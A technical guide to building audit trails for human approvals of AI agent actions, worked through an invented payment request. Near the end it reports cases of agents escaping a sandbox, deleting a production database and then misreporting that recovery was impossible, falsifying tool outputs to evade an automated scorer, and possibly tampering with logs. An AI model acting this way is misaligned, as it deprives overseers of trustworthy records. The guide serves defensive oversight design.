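# Audit trails for AI agent approvals: what to record, where to store it, and how to link a request to a later decision

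## What an approval record is and the questions it must answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or starting a payment. Many organisations make the agent wait for a person's approval before it takes an action that is expensive or hard to undo. The approval record shows what the agent asked to do, who decided, and what then happened. An audit trail keeps these records in chronological order so that someone who was not present can check them later.

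The model only produces text. The harness is the software that passes messages to the model, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. A tool call is a structured instruction that names a tool and gives its arguments, for example a payment function with a payee and an amount. An approval gate is the component that holds a proposed action until an authorised person decides. A session is one continuous period of work by an agent or a person. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value that works as a fingerprint, because the same input always gives the same value and changing a single character in practice gives a different one.

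Approval gates differ in how much they let through. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows where the agent can show the user a proposed action and wait for approval before it writes a file, runs a command or submits a workflow. Reading needs no permission, and neither do edits in the user's own project directories, but a write elsewhere in the home directory always requires approval because it could change the agent's own permission settings. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general arrangement in which rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The aim is to avoid prompting people so often that they approve by reflex. In such a system's records, "approved" can mean that a rule allowed the action and no person looked at it.

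### The invented case of request apr-204

The following example is invented. A company lets a program called invoice-agent prepare payments to suppliers, with an approval gate in front of the payment tool. On Friday 6 November 2026 at 17:42 UTC, in session s-311, invoice-agent files approval request apr-204 to pay a supplier $48,200. The request is valid for 72 hours. Nobody answers that evening, so the harness saves the run's state and the session ends.

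Dana Reyes approves the request in console session c-902 on Monday 9 November at 09:05 UTC, 63 hours and 23 minutes after the agent filed it and 8 hours and 37 minutes before it would have lapsed. The agent then resumes in a new session, s-340, and sends the payment through the company's payment gateway.

Session s-311 records the proposal, c-902 the decision, and s-340 the payment, so explaining the payment requires all three. Someone may also have corrected the invoice or changed the supplier's bank details over the weekend.

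### What a later reader asks

Suppose that in March the supplier complains that the money never came. Whoever picks up apr-204 will want to know:

- What exactly did the agent propose?
- What did the approver see?
- Who decided, when, and with what authority?
- Did the action that ran match the one the person approved?
- What was the result?

A log line that reads "Dana Reyes approved" answers few of these questions. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of "Alice approved", which doesn't show which item, policy version or workflow path her approval covered. For a payment, the crucial details are the effect-setting arguments, the values that determine what happens in the world, such as the payee's account and the amount. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that lists a database call but omits the query and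 the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the call.

Dana Reyes based her decision on what the console showed her, which might have been a supplier name and a total, with no account number. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that logs may preserve the outcome of a review without the evidence the reviewer looked at. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends storing the full context (the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences) before notifying the reviewer. The trade publication TechTarget calls this fuller record a "decision trail" and reserves "audit trail" for what happened, when, and whether somebody approved it. The distinction is sound, but there is little reason to keep two records, because an approval trail is incomplete without what the approver saw.

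Authority is harder to establish than identity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface. The mail gateway logged the delivery. The firm's policy required a grant, which is a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues and other systems can verify, but the server has no grant for that email. The agent's log establishes only that the interface registered a confirmation under a certain user's account. Similarly, a name beside apr-204 does not prove that Dana Reyes had the authority to release 48,200 dollars that Monday.

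The gap has opened partly because of how agents hold credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the person who approved a change to a shared code base was typically the person whose login was used to make it. Now the agent process may hold the credential while the person reviews somewhere else, and the change can go through without the person's involvement.

Whether the action matched the decision is a separate question. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed public workflows from n8n, an automation tool, once with Approve and once with Reject. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after Reject. Three of these never checked the approval value, and one of them published a social-media post. The fourth took its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved" there. The researchers picked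 workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The results do show that a system can accurately record a refusal and still carry out the refused action.

An agent's report is weak evidence of the result. Engineering guidance from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked", while the actual outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For apr-204, the equivalent of the database is the payment gateway's record.

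### Transcript, trace, saved run state and audit trail

Organisations often believe they have an approval record because they keep one of three other things. Each is useful for its own purpose.

A chat transcript contains the messages exchanged by a person and an agent. (Anthropic uses "transcript" more broadly, for the complete record of a run, including tool calls, and treats "trace" as a synonym.) Much of what a reader learns from a chat transcript is the agent's account of itself, and that account is incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log, and reports from sessions that later needed human correction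 were no more or less complete than the rest. These proportions may not carry over to an agent that makes a single payment, since it has less to leave out, but the transcript would still rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

A debugging trace is better in this respect because the harness writes it as the calls happen. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a trace can contain: instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, and messages between agents. Developers use traces to find faults, which doesn't require protecting the entries against later editing. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, in which a reader can detect later changes. Nian and colleagues add that current traces rarely mark approvals and retries as separate phases. In the invented case,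 the traces also miss the decision, because they cover only s-311 and s-340, where the agent worked, and the decision happened in c-902. AWS advises customers to pair the agent's traces with the approval application's logs.

Saved run state is the stored data from which a paused run can continue. It may include the pending call and a stored "yes", but these don't prove that the approved action ran. Deng and colleagues tested this in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. In workflows with a paused parallel join or a routing step, CrewAI kept the approval and the business data but did not reschedule the approved step. Of 672 approved actions, 336 never ran. None of the 672 rejected actions ran either, as intended. Once the researchers fixed the scheduling, every approved action completed. The runs repeat 42 source tasks under varied conditions, so the 50% failure rate reflects the test design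 as much as the software. In the invented case, the same failure would leave Dana Reyes's "yes" on disk but the payment unmade, and the supplier would be the first to notice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit trail as a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct a security-relevant transaction from inception to result. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the record doesn't include the first attempt, a reader sees only the approved email and cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

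The table below compares the four for the invented request. The last column assumes an audit trail built for the purpose. Many products' default logs are not built for it.

| Question about apr-204 | Chat transcript | Debugging trace | Saved run state | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | A description in prose | Yes, in s-311 | Yes, until the harness overwrites it | Yes |
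| What did Dana Reyes see? | No | No | No | Yes, if the console stored it |
| Who decided, when, with what authority? | No | At most a returned "yes" | At most a stored "yes" | Yes |
| Did the payment match the approval? | No | Only if someone joins s-311, c-902 and s-340 by hand | No | Yes |
| What was the result? | The agent's claim | The gateway's reply, as the harness logged it | No | Yes, from the gateway's own record |

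### Who reads the trail

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says that accountability requires identifiable actors, a way to question them, the possibility of consequences, and records that support all three. The people with an interest in apr-204 would need different things from those records.

An incident investigator working backwards from a payment that went wrong needs to know what arguments were submitted and where the account number first appeared, since an attacker may have planted it in a document the agent read. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reconstruction on 64 saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their sources with local labels such as "in-3". When the researchers withheld the table that ties labels to records, Sonnet, one of the two language models doing the reconstruction,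 still asserted a source in 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the table. It guessed correctly in 22 of them. An investigator has to show where a finding comes from, and a correct guess doesn't do that, so any label in the log of s-311 needs its meaning stored with it.

The auditor usually tests a claim about a whole period, such as that a person approved every supplier payment in November, rather than a single approval like apr-204. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence (the recorded events did happen) and completeness (every event is in the record). The entries for apr-204 could be flawless and the claim still false, because another payment has no entry. Nian and colleagues show that when a log omits a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule becomes undecidable, however many events the log contains. If the November entries omit each approver's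 spending limit, the auditor cannot tell from them whether the approvals were valid.

An affected customer, or in the invented case the supplier, usually has the least access and needs reasons that an outsider can follow. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a standard that suits this reader well. Using only the record and the items it cites, a person should be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it covers, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true, which nobody can establish by checking the record alone. Practice falls short of this standard even where the law prescribes a format. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the coding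 with the author checking it, and the subject was content moderation, but a supplier whose payment was refused could face the same problem.

Dana Reyes may have to defend her decision if the invoice turns out to be a forgery, so she needs a copy of what the console showed her and a reason that she wrote down when she approved. Brandes argues that if an explanation did not exist when the decision took effect, a reader cannot tell whether it is accurate or a rationalisation. Brandes also points to the US Supreme Court, which restated in 2020 that courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. A comment box on the approval screen is an easy way to record her reason. According to Zhao, though, no record can show what she understood when she clicked.

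### The order of work

The order of steps in building a trail depends on what cannot be repaired later. The builder chooses the fields first, because no later step can recover an unrecorded value. The next step is to store the entries where the agent cannot rewrite them, and then to add integrity protection so that a reader can detect an altered or missing entry. After that the builder links the sessions, which in the invented case means carrying the identifier apr-204 through s-311, c-902 and s-340. Only then can the system check the approval against the pending payment before any money moves. How long to keep the entries depends on the law and on the personal data in them. Finally, the builder tests the trail by picking a payment, giving the trail to someone who did not build it, and seeing how many of the five questions that person can answer.

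## Which events and fields to record

Many approval systems keep one database row per request and overwrite it with each update. In the invented case, the status of apr-204 would be "pending" on Friday evening, "approved" on Monday at 09:05 and "paid" a few seconds later. An investigator in March would see "paid" and the time of the last update, but could not tell whether the approval came before the 72-hour deadline or whether somebody changed the account number over the weekend.

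An audit trail should record each thing that happens to a request as a new event and leave earlier events unchanged. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) takes this approach to an agent's permissions. Each change gets a record of the old state, the new state, the trigger and whoever was responsible, so an auditor can read the records in order and work out what the agent had permission to do at any moment. The console can keep a status row to show which requests are pending, provided the software computes the row from the events.

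### The event sequence

Ten events cover the life of an approval request. No single request goes through all of them, and apr-204 produces six.

| Event | What has happened | Component that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The harness has submitted a tool call that needs approval | Approval gate |
| Shown | The request has appeared on someone's screen | Approval console |
| Approved | A person or a rule has allowed the action | Approval gate |
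| Rejected | A person or a rule has refused it | Approval gate |
| Edited | Someone has changed the arguments | Approval gate |
| Expired | The deadline has passed without a decision | Approval gate |
| Withdrawn | The agent or a person has cancelled the request | Approval gate |
| Resumed | A session has loaded the saved run state and continued | Harness |
| Executed | The harness has sent the approved call to the tool | Harness |
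| Outcome | The outside system has accepted, refused or completed the action | Second writer |

A second writer is a party outside the harness, such as the payment gateway, that keeps its own record of the same actions. In general, the component that observes an event should record it. Kühlewind and Birkholz divide the work along these lines, with user-facing systems recording prompts and approvals, agents recording their actions, and services recording the requests they receive. The service should record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported.

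The approval gate should copy the arguments for the "requested" event from the pending tool call, not from the agent's message to the approver. That message only describes the payment, and the description could be wrong.

An approver who corrects the amount is approving a different payment from the one the agent proposed. The "edited" event should therefore contain both sets of arguments and the name of the person who made the change, and the approval has to refer to the new set. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format with a field for the action the agent would have taken if nobody had intervened.

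The log should record an event when a request expires. Otherwise, a later reader can't distinguish a request that nobody answered from one whose answer is missing from the log. Withdrawals should be recorded for the same reason, and the event should identify who withdrew the request, because an agent that keeps withdrawing and refiling requests may be looking for a more lenient approver.

"Executed" and "outcome" are separate events because the harness can send a payment and crash before the reply arrives. An "executed" event with no outcome means that the result is unknown and someone should check with the gateway. An outcome can also change: a gateway may accept a payment on Monday and the receiving bank may return it on Wednesday, which requires a second outcome event. An approval with no "executed" event after it indicates a different fault, which Deng and colleagues found in CrewAI.

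Kühlewind and Birkholz want a record of any action that the agent should have escalated to a person but didn't. The sequence omits this event because an approval gate cannot record an action that never reached it. Only the gateway's own list of payments would show the action.

### The fields and what each one establishes

Every event needs the request identifier, but only the "requested" event needs the expiry time.

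| Field | Question it answers | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Which request does this event concern? | That Friday's proposal and Monday's decision belong together |
| Agent identifier | Which agent asked? | Which other requests came from the same agent |
| Session identifier | In which period of work did this happen? | Which agent run or console login produced the event |
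| Agent and model version | What software made the proposal? | Whether a faulty version also made other requests |
| Tool | What would the agent use? | Whether the call would send a payment or only draft one |
| Effect-setting arguments | What exactly would happen? | The amount and account in question |
| Argument digest | Are these the same arguments as before? | That a copy kept elsewhere is the original |
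| What the approver was shown | What did the person have to go on? | Whether the page left out or misstated something |
| Policy version | Which rules applied at the time? | Whether the payment needed one approver or two |
| Risk level | How did the system rate the action? | Why the request went to this approver |
| Expiry | Until when could someone approve? | Whether a late approval still counted |
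| Approver identity and authentication method | Who decided, and how did the system know? | How easily someone else could have used the account |
| Approver's authority | Could this person approve this action? | Whether the approval was valid |
| Decision | Was the answer yes or no? | Whether the agent had permission |
| Reason | Why did the approver decide this way? | Whether a later explanation matches the one given at the time |
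| Times | In what order did things happen? | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Execution result | What did the outside system do? | Whether the payment went through |

The agent identifier is unreliable if the agent can choose it. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes a product from the company Keel API that takes the agent's identity from the credential it presents and overrides any other name the agent gives. A flag in the record shows that the identity came from the credential, but doesn't prove that the identity is still valid.

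Both the "requested" and "resumed" events should record versions. An operator may upgrade the agent while a payment awaits approval, so a payment proposed on Friday may be sent by different software on Monday.

The approver field should record how the person logged in as well as their name, because a password that a colleague might know is much weaker evidence of identity than a passkey, a login key that works only with the person's own device or account. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys, for users who delegate authority to an agent. It also requires the system to tie any confirmation in the agent's own interface to a grant from the authorisation server. The authority field should therefore contain the grant's identifier, along with the approver's spending limit on that day. If a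 rule gave the approval, the field should name the rule.

Each event needs two timestamps, one for when it happened and one for when the store received the entry. A long gap between them may have a harmless cause, such as a network failure, but it could also mean that someone wrote the entry after the fact. Sharif recommends recording times in UTC with millisecond precision and suggests comparing the agent's timestamps with those of outside systems, since an agent that controls its own clock could get the time wrong or falsify it.

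### Recording what the approver saw

The console should save the content it displays, in readable form, when it displays it. Rebuilding the page later from a saved template is unreliable. Suppose the console for apr-204 takes the account number from Friday's pending call but looks up the supplier's name in the company's database each time the page opens. If someone edits the supplier's entry in December, the rebuilt page will show a name that Dana Reyes never saw.

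Text is easy to search and compare, but it doesn't record the layout. An account number that sat below the edge of the screen, or behind a "show details" link, is in the text even though the approver may never have seen it. A screenshot records the layout but takes more storage and contains more personal data. A reasonable compromise is to save the text, the page version, and a note of which parts the page hid or cut short until the viewer clicked.

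Users sometimes approve requests outside the console. Kasselman and colleagues describe an authorisation server that sends a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves the request. The notification may have room for little more than a supplier name and a total. In that case, the "shown" event must contain the notification's text, because the user didn't base the decision on the fuller console page.

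If the approver opens the request twice, the trail should have two "shown" events, and the "approved" event should reference the one that was on screen when they decided. The timestamps also show how long the page was open. An approval two seconds after the page loaded suggests that the person didn't read much, although a long interval doesn't prove that they did.

### The agent's reason is a claim

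An agent usually explains its request, for example by saying that the invoice is due and matches the purchase order. The trail should include this explanation because the approver read it and may have relied on it. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for a mistaken payment as easily as for a correct one. The field should have a name such as "agent_claim", so that nobody later mistakes "matches the purchase order" for the result of a check. If the payment software compared the invoice with the purchase order, the result should be recorded in a separate field, along with the name of the component that made the comparison.

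Numbers from an agent need the same label, because in a log they look like measurements. Sharif's format has an optional risk score from 0 to 1, which is the agent's own assessment, and a confidence score for decisions. For apr-204, the risk level should come from a policy engine (software that applies the company's written rules) that the agent cannot influence, and the record should show that it did.

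According to Munoz, Keel's product similarly treats an identity as unknown by default if the caller has merely asserted it. The claim therefore cannot satisfy a rule that allows an action or help the caller avoid a rule that forbids it. The same policy would suit an agent's stated reasons. The approver may consider them, but no automatic rule should depend on them.

### Published minimum lists

Several organisations and individuals have published lists of what to record. Most come from Internet-Drafts, proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft lapses within six months unless its authors renew it, and remains work in progress until the IETF approves it.

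The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes a model called AIMS, short for Agent Identity Management System. The IETF's working group on software identity, WIMSE, has adopted it, and the status page for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, last updated on 9 September 2026, names draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. Section 11 of the July 2026 revision requires tamper-evident audit records, and every audit event must record at least seven items:

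- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system on whose behalf the agent acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time, and an identifier that ties the event to its transaction or request
- any risk state, or assessment of the agent's software and environment, that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or remediation, and its cause

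For apr-204, a log could meet the fourth item, "action requested", by recording "create payment" without the amount or the account. An implementer could read "action" to include the arguments, but the list doesn't name them, and a developer in a hurry will log the function name. The list also omits the approver. Its second item covers the person for whom the agent acts, perhaps the head of accounts, who may not be the person who approved the payment. None of the seven items covers the result of the action, although Kasselman and colleagues separately recommend that operators be able to reconstruct a whole task, including the resulting actions. These gaps are less surprising in a document about authorisation in general, since an authorisation server makes most such decisions without asking anyone.

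An older and broader list is control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures that many organisations use. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page reproduces its six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* gives examples from the accompanying guidance, such as user identifiers, file names, and indications of success or failure.

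AU-3 predates AI agents but covers some things that the AIMS list omits. It includes the outcome, and if the approval is recorded as its own event, the "identity" item covers Dana Reyes. The supplier's account is arguably an "object" of the payment. However, AU-3 doesn't mention amounts or what a person saw before deciding.

Sharif's format is more detailed and requires eleven fields in every record: its own identifier, the time, the agent, the agent's version, the session, the type of action, the details of the action, the outcome, a trust level, a pointer to the previous record, and a hash of that record. One of its seven action types is "escalation", for when the agent hands a matter to a person, but there is no type for the person's reply. The reply can go in an optional field called "human_override", which has room for an operator, a reason and the original action, though the name suggests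 that the person changed something rather than simply approved it.

The format can also mislead anyone who searches the log for approvals. Its "decision" type records decisions the agent makes by itself, and "approve" is one of the suggested values. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent records its own "approve" decision with a confidence of 0.97, then transfers 500 pounds. A search for "approve" in such a log would return the agent's decisions rather than a person's, so the word "approved" should have only one meaning throughout a trail.

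Munoz matches each of the seven AIMS items to a field in Keel's record, which the company calls a Permit. He notes that AIMS leaves the format of the evidence open. Keel's format is useful because it includes two digests, one of the request the system authorised and one of the request it sent. Munoz acknowledges that Keel's software doesn't currently fill in the person the agent acts for, and that it doesn't calculate a risk score. The decision can be "allow", "deny" or "challenge", and the mapping has no separate field for a human approver.

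Even an otherwise careful design can easily omit the arguments of an agent's call, as the sample records by Kühlewind and Birkholz do. In these records, which use placeholder field names, a user approval adds permission to write to a calendar. The matching action record shows that the agent called "create_event", but not the event's title or time. That may be enough for a calendar. The equivalent records for a payment would show that Dana Reyes allowed invoice-agent to make payments and that it made one, but not whether the amount was 48,200 dollars or 4.8 million.

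| Item | AIMS, section 11 | AU-3 | Agent Audit Trail | Keel Permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool | Yes | As an object of the event | Yes, for tool calls | Yes |
| Arguments | Not named | Not named | Hash only | Hash of the request body; an "actions" field may hold more |
| Human approver | No | If the decision has its own event | Optional | No separate field |
| What the approver saw | No | No | Optional hash | No |
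| Expiry of the request | No | No | No | As a status |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Execution result | Not among the seven | Yes | Yes | As a closing status |

None of these lists alone would be enough to answer the supplier's complaint. AU-3 is a sensible base because it applies to any event, and AIMS adds the identifier that links events. The builder has to add the arguments, the approver and the display.

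### Computing the argument digest

An argument digest is a hash of the effect-setting arguments in one fixed form. It lets a reader, or a program, confirm that two events concern the same arguments without comparing them value by value. The fixed form matters because the same data can look different as text. Here are two versions of the arguments for apr-204, in the common data format JSON:

```json
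{"payee_account": "ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193", "amount": 48200.00,
 "currency": "USD", "invoice": "INV-EXAMPLE-88"}
```

```json
{"amount": 48200, "currency": "USD",
 "invoice": "INV-EXAMPLE-88", "payee_account": "ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193"}
```

They describe the same payment, but hashing the raw text would give two unrelated values. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, solve this with a single standard way of writing JSON, also known as RFC 8785. The RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's documents, lists it as informational rather than as an official standard, but other specifications build on it, including Sharif's. The computation has four steps:

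1. Collect the effect-setting arguments in a JSON object.
2. Sort the names into a fixed order, remove the spaces and line breaks between elements, and write numbers and strings as JavaScript does.
3. Encode the resulting text as bytes in UTF-8 and compute its SHA-256 hash. (SHA-256 is a widely used hash function.)
4. Write the hash as 64 hexadecimal characters and store it with the name of the method.

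Or, as a formula:

digest = hex(SHA-256(JCS(arguments)))

After the second step, both versions above become the same text:

```json
{"amount":48200,"currency":"USD","invoice":"INV-EXAMPLE-88","payee_account":"ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193"}
```

Sorting removes the difference in order, and JavaScript writes both 48200.00 and 48200 as 48200 because it treats them as the same number. Both versions therefore give the same digest, which might look like `sha256:7d1e…c09b` (a made-up value).

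The scheme makes the text uniform, but it doesn't standardize different ways of writing the same value. If one program sends the amount as the number 48200 and another sends it as the string "48200.00", the digests differ. The same goes for "USD" and "usd", or for an account number with and without spaces. Reordering the items in a list, such as a batch of payments, also changes the digest. The builder should settle these conventions before hashing anything. For money, a whole number of cents is a safe choice because it avoids the rounding that affects decimal fractions in JavaScript.

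The opposite error is to leave something out. Munoz points out that the digest in Keel's Permit covers the body of a request but not its address, method or headers. The same body would give the same digest whether it was sent to a test system or to the live payment system. An argument digest likewise shows only that the arguments are equal, so the record must also include the tool's name and address, and any check before execution must compare them too.

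Two systems also need to serialise data the same way before hashing it. Sharif requires RFC 8785 for hashing whole records and forbids any alternative, but for tool parameters the format requires only a hash of the "serialized" parameters and doesn't specify how to serialise them. Two programs could both follow that instruction correctly and produce different hashes for the same payment.

### Full arguments or only a digest

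Some designers keep the digest and leave the arguments out of the trail. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records, and anyone who needs the originals must keep them in a separate system with its own access controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly want their format to let a public log hold a hash of a conversation while the content stays elsewhere. Arguments can include bank details, medical notes or passwords, and a trail may have many readers and last for years. A breach does less damage if the trail contains only hashes.

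But a digest can only confirm a value that somebody already has. When the supplier complains in March, the investigator needs to know which account the approved payment named. If the separate system has deleted its copy by then, the investigator can show that Dana Reyes approved a particular set of arguments, but not what they were. The arrangement therefore works only if the separate copy lasts as long as the trail.

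An outsider can also recover data from a digest by guessing. If they know the invoice number, the currency and the supplier's account, they only have to guess the amount. Amounts up to 100,000 dollars have ten million possible values in cents, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a minute to find the match. Sharif acknowledges that audit records may contain personal data "even in hashed form". Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this kind of guessing, but then only someone with the key can check a digest.

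For a payment like apr-204, the trail should contain the full effect-setting arguments, because there are only four, the finance department already has them on file, and any dispute is likely to be about them. Later events should refer to the arguments by their digest instead of repeating them. For an agent that sends emails, it is better to keep the recipients and subject in the trail and put the message body and attachments in a restricted store, with a digest of each in the trail. A separate store is also easier to redact where the law requires an organisation to delete personal data. Passwords and access tokens should not be recorded in either place. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging only an identifier or a hash of a token.

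### The complete record of apr-204

The records below, including the digests, are invented. The request was neither edited nor rejected, so six events cover it. Dana Reyes opened the page at 09:01 and approved the request at 09:05. The approval record refers to the earlier "shown" event and repeats the argument digest from Friday.

The "executed" event includes an idempotency key, a value sent with an action so that retrying the action does not repeat its effect. If the harness loses its connection and resends the payment, the gateway recognises the key and pays only once. The outcome event comes from the gateway's own record, so it shows the amount and account the gateway received. It has no session identifier because the gateway is not part of the agent's sessions. Its result is "accepted", and the gateway would add another outcome event if the bank later returned the money. A production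 system would also add a hash to each entry to link it to the previous one.

```json
[
  {
    "event_id": "ev-01",
    "event": "requested",
    "request_id": "apr-204",
    "session_id": "s-311",
    "written_by": "approval-gate",
    "occurred_at": "2026-11-06T17:42:00.000Z",
    "stored_at": "2026-11-06T17:42:00.210Z",
    "agent_id": "invoice-agent",
    "agent_id_source": "credential",
    "agent_version": "3.4.1",
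    "model_version": "example-model-7",
    "tool": "payments.create",
    "tool_address": "https://gateway.example/live/payments",
    "arguments": {
      "amount": 48200,
      "currency": "USD",
      "invoice": "INV-EXAMPLE-88",
      "payee_account": "ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193"
    },
    "argument_digest": "sha256:7d1e…c09b (illustrative)",
    "digest_method": "RFC 8785, SHA-256",
    "policy_version": "payments-policy-12",
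    "risk_level": "high",
    "risk_set_by": "policy-engine",
    "expires_at": "2026-11-09T17:42:00.000Z",
    "agent_claim": "The invoice is due and matches the purchase order."
  },
  {
    "event_id": "ev-02",
    "event": "shown",
    "request_id": "apr-204",
    "session_id": "c-902",
    "written_by": "approval-console",
    "occurred_at": "2026-11-09T09:01:20.000Z",
    "stored_at": "2026-11-09T09:01:20.180Z",
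    "viewer": "dana.reyes",
    "page_version": "approval-page-5.2",
    "displayed": {
      "supplier": "Example Supplier Ltd",
      "amount": "48,200.00 USD",
      "payee_account": "ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193",
      "invoice": "INV-EXAMPLE-88",
      "agent_claim": "The invoice is due and matches the purchase order."
    },
    "hidden_until_clicked": []
  },
  {
    "event_id": "ev-03",
    "event": "approved",
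    "request_id": "apr-204",
    "session_id": "c-902",
    "written_by": "approval-gate",
    "occurred_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:00.000Z",
    "stored_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:00.150Z",
    "decided_by": {
      "type": "person",
      "id": "dana.reyes",
      "authentication": "passkey"
    },
    "authority": {
      "payment_limit": 50000,
      "currency": "USD",
      "grant_id": "grant-example-17"
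    },
    "policy_version": "payments-policy-12",
    "shown_event": "ev-02",
    "argument_digest": "sha256:7d1e…c09b (illustrative)",
    "reason": "Checked against the delivery note."
  },
  {
    "event_id": "ev-04",
    "event": "resumed",
    "request_id": "apr-204",
    "session_id": "s-340",
    "written_by": "harness",
    "occurred_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:08.000Z",
    "stored_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:08.120Z",
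    "previous_session_id": "s-311",
    "agent_id": "invoice-agent",
    "agent_version": "3.4.1",
    "model_version": "example-model-7"
  },
  {
    "event_id": "ev-05",
    "event": "executed",
    "request_id": "apr-204",
    "session_id": "s-340",
    "written_by": "harness",
    "occurred_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:11.000Z",
    "stored_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:11.090Z",
    "tool": "payments.create",
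    "tool_address": "https://gateway.example/live/payments",
    "argument_digest": "sha256:7d1e…c09b (illustrative)",
    "idempotency_key": "apr-204-payment"
  },
  {
    "event_id": "ev-06",
    "event": "outcome",
    "request_id": "apr-204",
    "session_id": null,
    "written_by": "payment-gateway",
    "occurred_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:12.000Z",
    "stored_at": "2026-11-09T09:05:14.300Z",
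    "idempotency_key": "apr-204-payment",
    "received": {
      "amount": 48200,
      "currency": "USD",
      "payee_account": "ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193"
    },
    "result": "accepted",
    "gateway_reference": "gw-example-5519"
  }
]
```

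## Storing the record where the agent cannot change it

The six events for apr-204 will help an investigator in March only if nobody has altered or deleted them since November. The agent is the first party to worry about, because it works on the systems that produce the log and often has permissions on the log itself.

### What an agent can reach

An agent can change whatever its tools can change. If it has a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, it can usually do anything the shell's operating-system account can do. If the harness runs under the same account, as it often does, the agent can edit the harness's log files. If the agent has a database credential that covers the audit table, it can rewrite or empty the table. An agent that can only call a payment function can change much less.

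An agent can damage the record without intending to. An agent freeing up disk space might delete old logs along with other files. An attacker could hide text in an invoice that instructs the agent to remove an entry. A model may also tamper with a log on purpose because an entry stands in the way of its task. Denying the agent permission to change or delete the record blocks all of these, so the builder doesn't have to predict which is most likely.

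A capable agent can sometimes reach more than its permissions allow. OpenAI's technical report on its security incident of July 2026 describes agents that had shared credentials for an internal software repository and exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights. Two agents later gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. These agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, so an invoice agent is unlikely to go as far. Still, an agent that escapes its sandbox could change a log stored on the same machine.

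### Cases of false, altered and incomplete records

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and no published evidence shows which explanation is correct.

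Whatever the cause, an audit entry based on the agent's message would have recorded the data as permanently lost. The deletion might also have destroyed an audit table in the same production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had since begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs and found at least 96, or roughly 7%, in which the agents had falsified the output of tool calls. The agents assumed that an automated scorer would check the transcripts for cheating, and their written reasoning about tampering concerned the scorer rather than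 human readers.

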